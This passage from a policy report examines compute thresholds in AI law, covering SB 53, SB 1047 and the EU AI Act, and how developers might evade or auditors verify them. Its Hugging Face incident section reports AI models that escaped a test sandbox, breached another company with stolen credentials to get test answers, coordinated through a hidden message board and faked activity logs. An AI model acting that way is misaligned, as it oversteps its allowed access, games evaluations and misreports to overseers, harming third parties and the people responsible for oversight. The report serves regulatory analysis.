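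### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

Until December 2026, the 10²⁶ FLOP line seemed likely to include nearly every leading model. On 30 November, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, associated the leading models with roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. These included some that had advanced the frontier, and some took considerably less, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

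McCandlish gave no totals for individual models and no counting method, but later clarified that the figure includes post-training and RL, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). The clarification doesn't cover whether Anthropic counts compute used for synthetic data, which the European total includes. A model that took 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and another 4 × 10²⁵ for synthetic data would be above 10²⁶ if the synthetic data compute were counted and below it otherwise.

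It is also unclear which models are below the line. A commenter on backslashN's post thinks the statement is consistent with the Mythos and Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, being above it, and guesses that Opus 4.5 to 4.8 are below it. If that is right, SB 53 covers Anthropic's best models but misses the tier below, including some that led the field when they came out.

Models below the line are not "frontier models" under California law, so Anthropic does not have to provide a transparency report when it releases one. The legislature chose this limit deliberately. An analysis by the Assembly's privacy committee lists excluding models below the compute threshold among the changes that narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns. The legislature acknowledged in the act's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose catastrophic risks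 and require further legislation. The findings do not address the possibility that a large company's models could be both at the frontier and below the threshold.

Anthropic may not be typical. McCandlish said the company believes it trains more efficiently than its competitors, although it cannot see their figures, and he attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms. Anthropic had been recommending a lower threshold since June, so the disclosure supports a position it already held. But a lower threshold would bring more of its models under regulation, and McCandlish expected it to affect Anthropic more than most other developers.

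### The results together

| Model | Gain over its starting model | SB 1047's fine-tuning clause | EU one-third ratio | SB 53's cumulative total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024: 39.2% (V3) to 79.8% | Miss: at most 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP, and V3 was not a covered model | Does not apply to DeepSeek's own model; would miss, at 5% | Miss: 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| s1 | AIME 2024: 26.7% to 50.0% | Miss: 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the base was not a covered model | Miss: 0.0003% | Miss: 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
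| VibeThinker-1.5B | AIME 2025: 4.3% to 74.4% | Miss: at most 5.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the base was not a covered model | Miss: about 3.5% | Miss: 1.7 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Composer 2 | Mainly in programming; size uncertain | Not marked, because Kimi K2.5 was not a covered model | Marked, at over 100%; a hit if the gain is large | Not marked, unless Cursor used 16 times Moonshot's compute |
| o1 | 15.5 index points over GPT-4o | Miss, unless GPT-4o took over 10²⁶ FLOP | Does not apply to OpenAI's own model; would miss, at 1 to 30% | Miss, unless GPT-4o took at least 7.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
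| Grok 4 | Unknown | Marked if pretraining took over 10²⁶ FLOP | Does not apply to xAI's own model; would mark it, at about 100% | Marked if pretraining took over 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Most Claude models of 2026 | Some were at the frontier | Not marked, because no base model under 10²⁶ FLOP was a covered model | Does not apply to Anthropic's own models | Miss for those at the frontier |

Seven cases are too few to give an error rate, and they are not a random sample. Cheap projects publish their budgets because low cost is their selling point, so the models that the rules miss are easy to find. The table still shows that the rules fail for different reasons. SB 1047 excludes most of these models because of the size of the base model, regardless of post-training. The European ratio excludes four of the seven because of who did the post-training.

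### Heavy spending with little to show for it

The table contains no clear false alarm, partly because the rules mark so few models and partly because companies seldom publish failed runs.

The closest documented case is OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss as dangerous as possible. By the company's own tests, the result did not substantially advance what open models could do in biology. If an outsider had done the same work with more than one-third of gpt-oss's original compute, the European rule would have flagged the resulting model, even though it would have been little more dangerous than others already available.

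Diminishing returns make false alarms more likely for the largest developers. OpenAI's charts show a gain of 16 points on the AIME for each tenfold increase in RL compute, so doubling the compute would add only about 5 points. If xAI had followed Grok 4 with a second RL run of the same size, and Grok 4's base was large enough for SB 1047, the result would have counted as another new covered model under the clause, for a gain of perhaps 5 points.

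Some post-training also does little to improve a model's skills. The last stage of R1's training, for example, mostly improved the style of its answers. A developer would have met SB 1047's compute condition by using 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP either for this kind of training or to train a model to hack.

### The Hugging Face incident

An incident in the summer of 2026 tested California's law. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with the usual safety filters off. The models ran in an isolated environment whose only outside connection was a service that fetched software libraries. They found a previously unknown flaw in that service, moved from machine to machine inside OpenAI's network and reached the internet. They then worked out that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data,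 might have the answers to the test, and broke into its systems with stolen credentials.

The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions within hours and stopped the intrusion before OpenAI had connected the activity to its own test. Mission Local, citing an investigation by METR, reports that about 1,200 agents found a message board that some of them had set up inside OpenAI's systems, and 700 joined the attack. Some also faked parts of their activity logs.

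SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director there, said the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. The reporting rule has its own thresholds, separate from any based on compute. According to KQED, a reportable incident must kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. Mission Local reports that dangerously deceptive behaviour also counts, but again only outside an evaluation.

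According to 凤凰网, McCandlish instead blamed reliance on the 10²⁶ FLOP line for leaving the incident outside regulation. That line could also have prevented reporting if the models were below it, but OpenAI has not published their total compute. As the state and KQED describe the law, the incident would not have been reportable even if each model had taken 10²⁷ FLOP, so lowering the threshold alone would not have closed this gap.

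Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the incident. Its required shutdown capability and yearly audits would have given the state more ways to act than SB 53's reporting rule. But SB 1047 used the same 10²⁶ FLOP line for original models, and the California Legislature's text of the bill gave a state agency until January 2027 to replace the initial definition. So whether Wiener is right may depend on the same unpublished totals.

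Congressman Ro Khanna, who opposed SB 1047, blames reinforcement learning for the incident. This is plausible, since RL rewards a model for passing a test and these models broke into another company to pass one. But nobody has linked the behaviour to the amount OpenAI spent on RL. Switching off the filters also increased the risk without any training, so that increase would not show up in any count of post-training compute.

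The incident did change the state's approach. In September 2026, Newsom issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), which cites AI agents working together to defeat security protocols. Experts then advised on a state report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, published in November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises its main recommendations: baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, broader incident reporting, and power to limit AI systems that design their own successors.

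As summarised there, none of these recommendations depends on a model passing 10²⁶ FLOP. Standards for all AI companies would cover developers whose models, including the Claude models McCandlish described, are below SB 53's threshold. Testing during development would also cover a model like the unreleased one in the Hugging Face attack, for which OpenAI did not yet owe a transparency report.

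## How a spending trigger could be avoided or go out of date

The developers of most of these models had no legal reason to keep their compute down. A spending trigger that imposed real duties would give them one, and a developer can often lower its count without giving up much capability. Better training methods also reduce the compute needed for a given capability, even when nobody is trying to avoid the rule. An authority can counter deliberate avoidance by changing what it counts, but to keep up with better methods it has to change the threshold.

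### Four routes below a threshold

In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) examine four techniques that let a developer reach a given capability with less training compute. They were writing about the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump has since revoked.

| Route | Estimated saving | Proposed remedy |
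|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning a smaller model heavily | Avoids training a larger model from scratch | Count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, in one run or several |
| Reusing earlier models, for example by distillation | Up to about 10 times less training compute | Regulate the new model whenever its teacher is above the threshold, or lower the threshold tenfold for such models |
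| Expanding a trained model with new parameters | 20 to 76% of training compute | Halve the threshold for expanded models, or cut it to a fifth |
| Using far more inference compute | About 100 times less training compute, for 100 to 1,000 times more inference | Convert the extra inference into training compute and add it to the total |

Fine-tuning is a loophole only if the law counts each training run separately. A developer could then train a model to just below the threshold and continue with a second run that is also below it. The AI Act and SB 53 close the loophole by adding the runs together. SB 1047 would have left it open, because its fine-tuning clause applied only to models the bill already covered.

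Pistillo and Villalobos would ignore small fine-tunes because there are too many to track. At the end of 2024, Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone. Pistillo and Villalobos chose 15% of the original training compute as the smallest addition that reliably improves general capability. In the 2022 Chinchilla study, a model's loss was proportional to its training compute raised to the power of −0.15. Random variation in the loss was about 1%, so they looked for a 2% improvement, which requires 0.98^(−1/0.15), or 1.144, times the original compute.

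That calculation assumes that fine-tuning works like more pretraining, but the experiments with RL show that fine-tuning can improve a model far more with less compute. R1's post-training came to about 5% of the cost of V3, so the 15% rule would have ignored it. The rule also misses some models just above the threshold. If a developer pretrains a model with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and fine-tunes it with 1.2 × 10²⁵, the total is over 10²⁶, but the fine-tuning doesn't count because it is only 13% of the pretraining compute.

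Reuse includes two reinforcement learning methods related to distillation. In "kickstarting", a trained agent teaches a new one, which may go on to surpass it. In "reincarnation", the developer uses earlier agents to speed up the training of a new one. The tenfold saving represents a wide range of results. In one experiment, distilled models matched undistilled ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold saving, while another team distilled a small model from Llama 2 with a 50-fold saving. Several of the other examples compare the sizes of teacher and student rather than their training compute.

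Pistillo and Villalobos also describe a developer that trains a teacher model above the threshold, never releases it, and sells only the smaller model distilled from it. Their remedy, regulating every model distilled from a regulated one, would work if the authority knows that the teacher exists. But the rule would be far too broad if it applied to every developer. The s1 team fine-tuned its model on answers from Gemini for $17, and if that Gemini model was above the threshold, the s1 model would have become a regulated frontier model too.

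In model expansion, a developer uses a small trained model to set some of the starting weights of a larger one, which then learns faster than it would from scratch. The amount of compute saved depends on the method, so the proposed US threshold for expanded models ranges from 2 × 10²⁵ to 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Counting inference compute toward the threshold is the hardest remedy to apply. By Pistillo and Villalobos's conversion, a 10²⁴ FLOP model that runs with 1,000 times its normal inference compute counts as a 10²⁶ FLOP model, which puts it over the European threshold. But users can often choose how much inference compute to pay for after the model is released, so a developer could not know the model's total in advance, and the same model would be regulated for one customer and not for another. Pistillo and Villalobos concede that monitoring would be difficult, with hundreds of models above 10²³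 FLOP. They also doubt that many companies would rely on extra inference compute just to avoid regulation, because it makes every answer more expensive.

An authority that adopted these conversion factors would have to decide whether to multiply them when a developer uses several techniques at once. Multiplying a tenfold reduction for distillation by a fivefold one for expansion would lower a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold to 2 × 10²⁴, low enough to cover DeepSeek-V3. The authority would also have to update the factors whenever the techniques improved.

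### Routes around a post-training count

Developers could also find other ways to avoid a rule that counts only post-training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes seven principles for counting, several of which would help prevent this.

| Route | Counting rule that would close it | What an auditor would need to see |
|---|---|---|
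| Splitting training into successive updates | Add up all updates since the last full risk assessment | Which saved weights each run started from and which it produced |
| Dividing the work between companies | Treat companies that work together as one developer | Contracts, payments and transfers of weights |
| Booking RL as research or product work | Count every run that contributed to the released model, whatever its label | Logs that trace the released weights and training data back to earlier runs |
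| Moving cost into data and environments | Add a separate cost threshold that includes these purchases | Invoices and licence terms |
| Distilling from another model | Count the cost of the teacher's answers and, if the developer built the teacher, of training it | The origin of the training examples, bills for model use and a list of unreleased models |
| Moving compute into pretraining | Count all training from the first run onwards | The training schedule, the data used at each stage and the saved checkpoints |

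Orrick advises those who modify models to keep a running total of the compute they use, so four updates of 20% each would count as 80% of the original compute. This would prevent developers from avoiding the threshold by splitting their work into smaller updates, as long as the rule sets a point at which the total returns to zero. Without a reset, every minor fix to a model that had passed the threshold would create another new model. The count could sensibly restart at the last full risk assessment, because that assessment covered everything the developer had done up to then.

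Casper and colleagues count several legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer. This covers a company that pays a contractor to run half of its RL, but not strangers who build on each other's published weights. They would exclude free, openly available resources from the count, because the costs of these resources are often impossible to trace and anyone can already use them. But they suggest that a developer should still count its own recent open releases, such as those from the six months before a project began. Otherwise, a company could leave out the cost of its base model by publishing it first.

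RL is easy to relabel because laboratories run it for many reasons. A company could call a large run an experiment and later build a product on the resulting weights. Casper and colleagues would count discarded runs as well as those the developer used. They criticise the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, for recommending that developers leave out discarded branches. Olmo 3's developers made four fine-tuning runs to pick a single setting, and all four would count if discarded runs were included, but only one if they were left out.

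One proposal would exempt work that only reduces risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that a spending threshold doesn't discourage it. The developer would have to justify each exemption in an itemised report. This requirement matters for reinforcement learning, where one run can mix refusal training with programming tasks. Such a run also improves the model's skills, so it should not qualify.

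Buying better data can also keep a compute count down. Human-written data costs money but uses no FLOP, while machine-generated data is cheap but takes a lot of computation. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend separate thresholds for cost and compute, either of which would trigger the rule. SB 1047 required a developer to exceed both, so a developer could avoid the clause by staying below one of them. A cost threshold can also count payments that have nothing to do with capability, such as the premium for exclusive use of RL tasks. An itemised report would let an authority leave them out.

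Distillation makes it hard to determine what a model cost. Casper and colleagues point out that DeepSeek's total of less than $6 million for V3 omitted the cost of its teacher, a model from the R1 series. The released R1 was built on V3's base model. If each total included the other in full, DeepSeek would count the same computation twice, so a rule has to specify how to divide costs between related models. When the teacher belongs to another company, the price of its answers is easier to establish than the computation used to produce them, but only if the developer paid openly. For the exchanges that Anthropic says MiniMax extracted from Claude, Anthropic's own records would be the best evidence.

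Moving compute into pretraining is especially effective against a trigger based on the ratio of post-training to pretraining compute. Suppose a developer uses 75 units of compute for pretraining and 30 for post-training, a ratio of 40%. If it moves 6 units of training on worked examples into the last stage of pretraining, the ratio falls to 24/81, or about 30%, although the total is the same and the finished model may be almost identical. The European rule avoids this problem because it counts all the training that an outside modifier does. A rule for original developers would have to define where pretraining ends, and developers could easily dispute whether mid-training counts as pretraining. A cumulative count of compute removes the incentive to move training between stages, but it misses later changes to large models.

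### What an auditor could see

Cloud companies could detect some attempts to split up a training job without looking inside a developer's business. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) compares such splitting to breaking up bank transactions to avoid money-laundering reports. A developer could run one job in stages, each on a different cloud account, and pass the partly trained weights along. It could also train on several accounts at once and synchronise them periodically, or disguise training as other work, such as a weather simulation.

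A cloud company already knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and it monitors network traffic and energy use. Seferis and Fist argue that if cloud companies also verified their customers' identities and reported large jobs to a central body, that body could probably recognise jobs that belong together. Running the stages one after another is easiest for a developer, because little changes except the logistics. Training across distant sites is less proven. The experiments Seferis and Fist cite used models of up to about a billion parameters and only four servers with eight chips each.

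Their optimism assumes that fewer than ten cloud companies can host the work and that the developer wants to finish within about 18 months. Both assumptions suit large pretraining runs better than post-training. Far more companies can host jobs as small as R1's final run, which took days, or s1's, which took minutes. Cloud companies also don't normally collect customers' code and data, so they could not tell whether an RL run was research or the last stage of building a product. If a developer owns its data centres, no cloud company monitors its runs.

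*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, November 2026) proposes slowing AI development by limiting the share of compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Each company would log and classify every job it runs, then publish how its compute was divided among the categories, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would verify the published figures. A log entry for research would include the chip-hours, the person responsible, the code and the data. An entry for inference would include the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training.

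A post-training trigger would depend heavily on that last item. In RL, the model's attempts are inference, and the proposal lists them under internal inference, alongside evaluations and the company's own coding agents. A log that covered only training jobs would have missed about five-sixths of the RL compute for the larger Olmo 3 model and over nine-tenths for the smaller one. Answers to customers raise a similar problem. They are ordinary sales, but if the company later trains on them, some of the compute used to produce them becomes part of making a new model. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, this accounts for 2% of a company's compute.

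Dean and Larsen count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. They would have AI and human reviewers classify the jobs, and admit that many cases are borderline. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, think the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification. They would rather count too much than too little, and they want a definition on which reasonable experts mostly agree. They also treat work that uses little computation as negligible. This is reasonable for slowing a whole company down, but a trigger meant to detect new capability would then miss capabilities produced with little computation.

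To check for mislabelling, the proposal would have the company describe a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it had classified as unrelated to capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. If a tenth of the compute in that category were mislabelled, the sample would have a 96% chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of including at least one mislabelled project. If only a hundredth were mislabelled, the chance would be 26%. The check would therefore probably catch large-scale relabelling but could easily miss a single modest run. It also works only if a reader can recognise a mislabelled project from the company's own description.

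Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method could not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. This figure is an estimate, not the result of a trial audit. In the accompanying blog post, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

Even an error of 6% would be too large for a spending trigger. A 6% error in Anthropic's computing expense for the first half of 2026 would be about $540 million, more than fifty times the $10 million in SB 1047. An audit of this quality could distinguish a company that uses 60% of its compute to improve its models from one that uses 20%, and still miss dozens of post-training runs. A spending trigger also needs to separate pretraining from post-training and one model from another, which the proposed categories don't do.

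Records are also useful only if they are complete. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) distinguishes between auditing whether a company used its visible compute as it says and auditing whether it has hidden compute. A developer that runs its RL on another company's chips could pass the first audit and fail the second.

Physical measurements might help catch a company that trains a model while claiming to serve customers. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) describes a test that uses the electric current supplied to a chip to tell training from declared inference. The test compares the current with a reference recording, and it can fail without warning if that recording is corrupted. It would be less useful for the part of RL in which the model writes its attempts, because that part is inference, and the current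 would not show what the company later did with the text.

### Evasion and ordinary efficiency

Pistillo and Villalobos call all four of their techniques potential loopholes, but developers use them mainly because they save money. The s1 team chose its examples carefully, and the ScaleRL researchers used higher precision in one layer. Both choices made it possible to reach a given score with a lower count, though neither team was trying to avoid a law. Heim and Koessler describe efficiency gains as the field's gradual progress and distinguish them from active circumvention.

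One way to tell evasion from an ordinary technical choice is to ask whether the developer would have done the same thing without the threshold. Splitting one job across several cloud accounts usually makes it slower and harder to manage, and disguising training as a weather simulation has no technical benefit, so avoiding a report is a likely motive for both. A law can prohibit and penalise such conduct. But distillation produces a model that is cheaper to run, which a company would want anyway. To enforce a ban on using distillation to stay below a threshold, an authority would have to prove the company's intent.

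Counting rules can work without proof of intent. A running total treats four updates the same whether the company split them up to avoid the rule or released them as they became ready. But counting rules can't correct for more efficient methods. If a developer learns to get the same result with a tenth of the FLOP, even an accurate and complete count will be a tenth as high.

### How each kind of threshold ages

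Suppose the training cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. A capability that first cost $10 million would cost $3.3 million after one year, $1.1 million after two and about $370,000 after three. A $10 million threshold would cover the first developer to reach that capability but not those who spend less to match it later. After three years, $10 million would buy a capability that would have cost $270 million at the start.

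The threefold rate is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. After three years, the figure is $1.25 million if the cost halves every year and $80,000 if it falls fivefold every year. The real rate also differs between tasks and can change suddenly, as it did when reasoning models arrived. The price of using a finished model can fall at a different rate from the cost of developing it.

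The 27-fold fall comes partly from cheaper computation and partly from methods that need fewer FLOP. If the computation available per dollar doubles every 2.1 years, as in the estimate that Heim and Koessler cite, it grows about 2.7-fold in three years. Better methods must then account for the remaining factor of 10. The example below applies these rates to thresholds close to those in existing rules.

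| Kind of threshold | Value at first | Value needed after three years to catch the same capability | Error if nobody intervenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed dollars | $10 million | $370,000 | 27 times too high |
| Fixed FLOP | 3 × 10²⁵ | 3 × 10²⁴ | 10 times too high |
| One-third of the original model's compute, for a 10²⁶ FLOP model | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Depends on the size of later base models |
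| Dollar figure revised every year | $10 million | $370,000 | Up to 3 times too high just before each revision |

A fixed dollar threshold goes out of date fastest because cheaper chips and better methods both reduce the spending needed to reach a given capability. SB 1047 would have made this slightly worse by raising its dollar amounts with inflation. Fine-tuning with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the bill's compute threshold, cost about $52 million at the prices used earlier. If chips kept improving at the same rate, that cost would fall below the bill's $10 million threshold after about five years. From then on, a developer could have met the FLOP condition but escaped the clause because its computing cost too little.

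Chip prices and the discounts that large customers negotiate don't affect a threshold set in FLOP, but better methods can make it outdated by achieving the same capability with less compute. Over time, either kind of fixed threshold can become too broad in some cases and too lax in others. As budgets grow, more companies will spend $10 million on routine improvements, so the authority will receive more reports about minor changes while missing cheap versions of the capability that worried legislators.

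The limit set by the ratio changes with the compute used to train base models, though not always in a useful direction. If developers use better methods to train equally good base models with a tenth of the compute, one-third of the original also falls tenfold, which is the change needed in the example. If base models keep using the same amount of compute, the limit is 10 times too high after three years, like the fixed FLOP threshold. Heim and Koessler report that training compute had been growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, base models would use 64 times as much after three years, and the ratio would allow modifications of 2.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about 640 times too high. The Claude models trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP suggest that leading models need not follow that trend.

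The ratio also lets a company avoid the rule by choosing a larger base model, even though that will often make the product more capable. For example, a modification that takes 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would exceed the European threshold on Qwen2.5-32B, where it is 43% of the original training compute of about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but not on Kimi K2.5, where it is 25% of about 5.9 × 10²⁴. An authority could prevent this by capping the threshold at a fixed amount of compute, but the cap would go out of date like any other fixed figure.

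Regular revision is the most direct way to keep a spending threshold from going out of date. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing thresholds every three or six months. With costs falling threefold a year, a six-month interval would keep the threshold from being off by more than a factor of 1.8. The European Commission can amend the AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold as technology changes, and can supplement it with benchmarks and other indicators. Frequent changes make planning harder, because a project could start below the threshold and finish above it. Applying the threshold in force on the day training begins would solve that, much as SB 1047 valued computing at the prices when training began.

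An authority also has to decide what a revision should preserve. If it wants the threshold to track a fixed capability, it has to lower it year after year. Heim and Koessler give reasons for raising it instead: experience may show that models just above the threshold are fairly harmless, society may become better at coping with attacks, and falling costs bring smaller companies within its scope. In the example, the revised threshold after three years is $370,000, little more than a company might spend today on adapting a mid-sized open model for customer service.

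## Alternatives to a spending trigger and who supports them

Some researchers would keep a compute threshold but use it only to choose which models to examine, so that it does less damage if it goes out of date. Others would lower the threshold, apply it to whole companies, or replace it with capability tests or a limit on pretraining loss. Few of these proposals count post-training spending separately, so most need another way to detect the capabilities that post-training adds.

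### A rough filter followed by tests

Heim and Koessler recommend pretraining compute as an "initial filter". A developer whose model crosses the threshold would notify the authority and evaluate the model, and the results would help determine which safeguards it needs. The authority could require some precautions from the start, as long as the developer could drop any that proved unnecessary. Most AI rules would not depend on compute.

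Heim and Koessler accept that measured capabilities are a better guide to danger than compute, but they defend compute as a filter because an authority can use it early and cheaply. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. No one could thoroughly test every modified version of every open model either. The authority could add other measures to the filter, such as the number of users, to catch models that are widely used but not especially large.

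For a filter, missing a dangerous model is worse than flagging a harmless one, because the dangerous model might never be tested, whereas the harmless model's developer would have to pay for a notification and some tests. This is a reason to set the threshold low, provided the initial duties are light.

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that training compute is a doubtful proxy for risk and that thresholds based on it may quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that this critique overlooks what thresholds are for and misrepresents the laws that use them. Hooker's warning about obsolescence has held up well. Two years later, most of the year's Claude models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Heim and Koessler also wanted regulators to update the threshold, but they thought the link between compute and risk might weaken gradually, whereas it weakened within months with the first reasoning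 models.

They also held that post-training seldom lets a model skip a generation. The best evidence against this is o3, which scored 22 index points higher than GPT-4o with almost the same pretraining loss. But the gain looks smaller when converted to compute. A GPT generation corresponds to roughly a hundredfold increase in pretraining compute, and Epoch AI estimated that o1's improvement was equivalent to about a tenfold increase, or half a generation on a logarithmic scale. If o1's 15.5-point gain was equivalent to a tenfold increase, o3's 22-point gain was equivalent to about a 26-fold increase, or seven-tenths of a generation. The true factor for o1 could be anywhere from 1 to 100, so these figures can't rule out a full generation for o3.

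The wider trend also looks more like faster progress than a single leap. Epoch AI reports a speedup in its own index in 2024 and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons in October of that year. So Heim and Koessler may have been right that one round of post-training rarely replaces a generation of pretraining, but they underestimated how much it could add.

For a filter, the size of the jump matters less than whether the base model was already above the threshold. If GPT-4o was, o1 and o3 came from a developer the authority was already watching. DeepSeek-R1 is a harder case because its base model, V3, took only a third of the compute at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Even with a well-placed filter, the authority has to repeat its tests. If it had tested GPT-4o and treated o3 as the same model, it would have relied on results 22 points out of date.

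### Lower and layered thresholds

Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP for large developers, a tenth of the figure in the three American state laws. The best argument for this lower threshold is Anthropic's own disclosure about its 2026 models.

At the prices used earlier, 10²⁵ FLOP costs about $17 million, which many companies could afford, but restricting the rule to large developers keeps most start-ups out. David Sacks has still warned that such a threshold could raise costs. The increase would depend on the duties attached. Publishing a report costs little compared with a $17 million training run, but repeated outside audits might be expensive. Large developers that sell in Europe already have to work out whether their models exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, so counting FLOP would add little work.

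If Cursor's reported share is right, Cursor's and Moonshot's training for Composer 2 took at least 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. That is above Anthropic's proposed threshold but could be far below California's. Cursor would have duties only if it also counted as a large developer. R1 and s1 would be below both thresholds.

A lower threshold, like any cumulative count, misses changes to models already above it, so the law still needs a way to decide when developers must retest them.

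Toby Ord has suggested layered thresholds, with a lower one for models trained to exploit inference compute. By Ord's rule of thumb, using 100 times as much inference compute improves performance about as much as using 25 times as much pretraining compute. To account for this, a regulator could set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP for ordinary models and 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reasoning models. A reasoning model built on Kimi K2.5 would exceed the lower threshold, but R1 would fall just below it.

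Ord's scheme comes close to a post-training trigger with no minimum amount, because the threshold depends on the kind of training, not on how much the developer spent on it. A fine-tuning run as small as s1's could move a large base model from the higher threshold to the lower one. That fits the evidence on cheap fine-tuning, but the regulator would have to define "trained to exploit inference compute", and it is unclear whether training on a thousand worked examples would qualify. The distinction has also become much less useful since Ord proposed it. Nearly all leading models now reason at length, so in practice the scheme would amount to one lower threshold for everyone.

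### Rules attached to the company

In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating the companies that develop frontier AI instead of individual models. For example, the rules could apply to a company based on its total spending on AI research.

Total spending avoids most of the accounting problems that make spending per model unreliable. Nobody has to decide which failed experiment belongs to which model, or whether mid-training counts as pretraining. A company gains nothing by splitting one update into four or by booking an RL run as research, because the total includes every run. It also covers the synthetic data, experiments and unreleased models that a count of final runs leaves out.

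It can also tolerate much larger errors. A threshold of, say, $1 billion a year would cover Anthropic even if half of the $9.74 billion it reported for research and development in the first half of 2026 had been spent on something else.

This approach still requires a definition of AI research. Westover and Sheffield, who want to limit the compute that companies use to improve capabilities, note that the simplest definition would count everything an AI company does, which would be easy to apply and hard to evade. They prefer a narrower definition that leaves companies compute for safety work and for serving outside customers, which spreads knowledge of what the models can do. A rule used only to decide which companies to supervise doesn't need such fine distinctions, at least for companies that do little except AI. For a company like Google, which has large advertising and cloud computing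 businesses, an authority would have to separate AI research from the rest.

Revenue is easier to check than research spending but less closely related to capability. A well-funded laboratory may have no revenue, while a retailer with a small AI team may have billions. SB 53 excludes such retailers by applying its revenue test only to companies that have trained a frontier model.

Some proposals in California would rely more heavily on company size. The Legislative Analyst's Office's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) describes a proposed ballot initiative to create a California AI Safety Commission, which would regulate companies that do substantial AI research and development in the state and exceed certain measures of scale. *Trust but Verify* (2026), written by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment, treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that will shape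 how SB 53 works for years.

The main objection is that small companies can produce capable models. A $1 billion threshold would not cover the smallest developer that Denain and Wu examined, and academic teams like the one behind s1 would fall far below it. Supporters can answer that most cheap projects draw out or copy abilities that a larger developer has already paid for. If that developer fine-tunes its own models to find their worst-case abilities before release, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, it may discover the danger before a small team does. This answer is weaker when the base model's developer is outside the regulator's reach, as Alibaba, which makes Qwen, is for an American state.

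A company rule also doesn't identify which of a company's models have become more capable. It works best for choosing which companies to supervise, with a separate rule for deciding when to test.

### Tests of capability and when to run them

Under a trigger based on test results, an improvement would count the same whether it cost $17 or $17 million. A regulator could impose new duties when a model succeeds at a listed dangerous task, or when it does much better than its predecessor. The companies' own policies have already moved toward triggers of this kind.

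The cost depends on what the tests involve. Automated tests can be cheap. AISI paid an average of $10 a run for its hacking tasks. At that rate, ten attempts at each of 200 tasks would cost $20,000, not counting the staff who build the tasks and check the results. Tests with people are much slower. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes threat simulations, in which novices attempt the main steps of a task such as making a biological weapon. Evaluators compare the success rates of novices with and without access to the model.

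A small trial of this kind can easily miss a real effect. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 20% with it, then by the standard formula a trial needs about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If 30% succeed with the model, about 60 in each group are enough. Few developers could repeat a 400-person trial after every update, which is one reason to start with cheap tests and reserve expensive ones for models that do well on the cheap ones.

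Automated tests have a similar limit. If a model fails a task in all of 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be nearly 10%. At that rate, an attacker who can try hundreds of times would succeed often. Evaluators may also fail to bring out a model's best performance. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* predicts scores on tests of software repair, hacking and AI research, with separate forecasts for simple agents and for agents with optimised scaffolds, tools and prompts. Apollo calls the lower forecast conservative, but a regulator would be more cautious to use the higher one.

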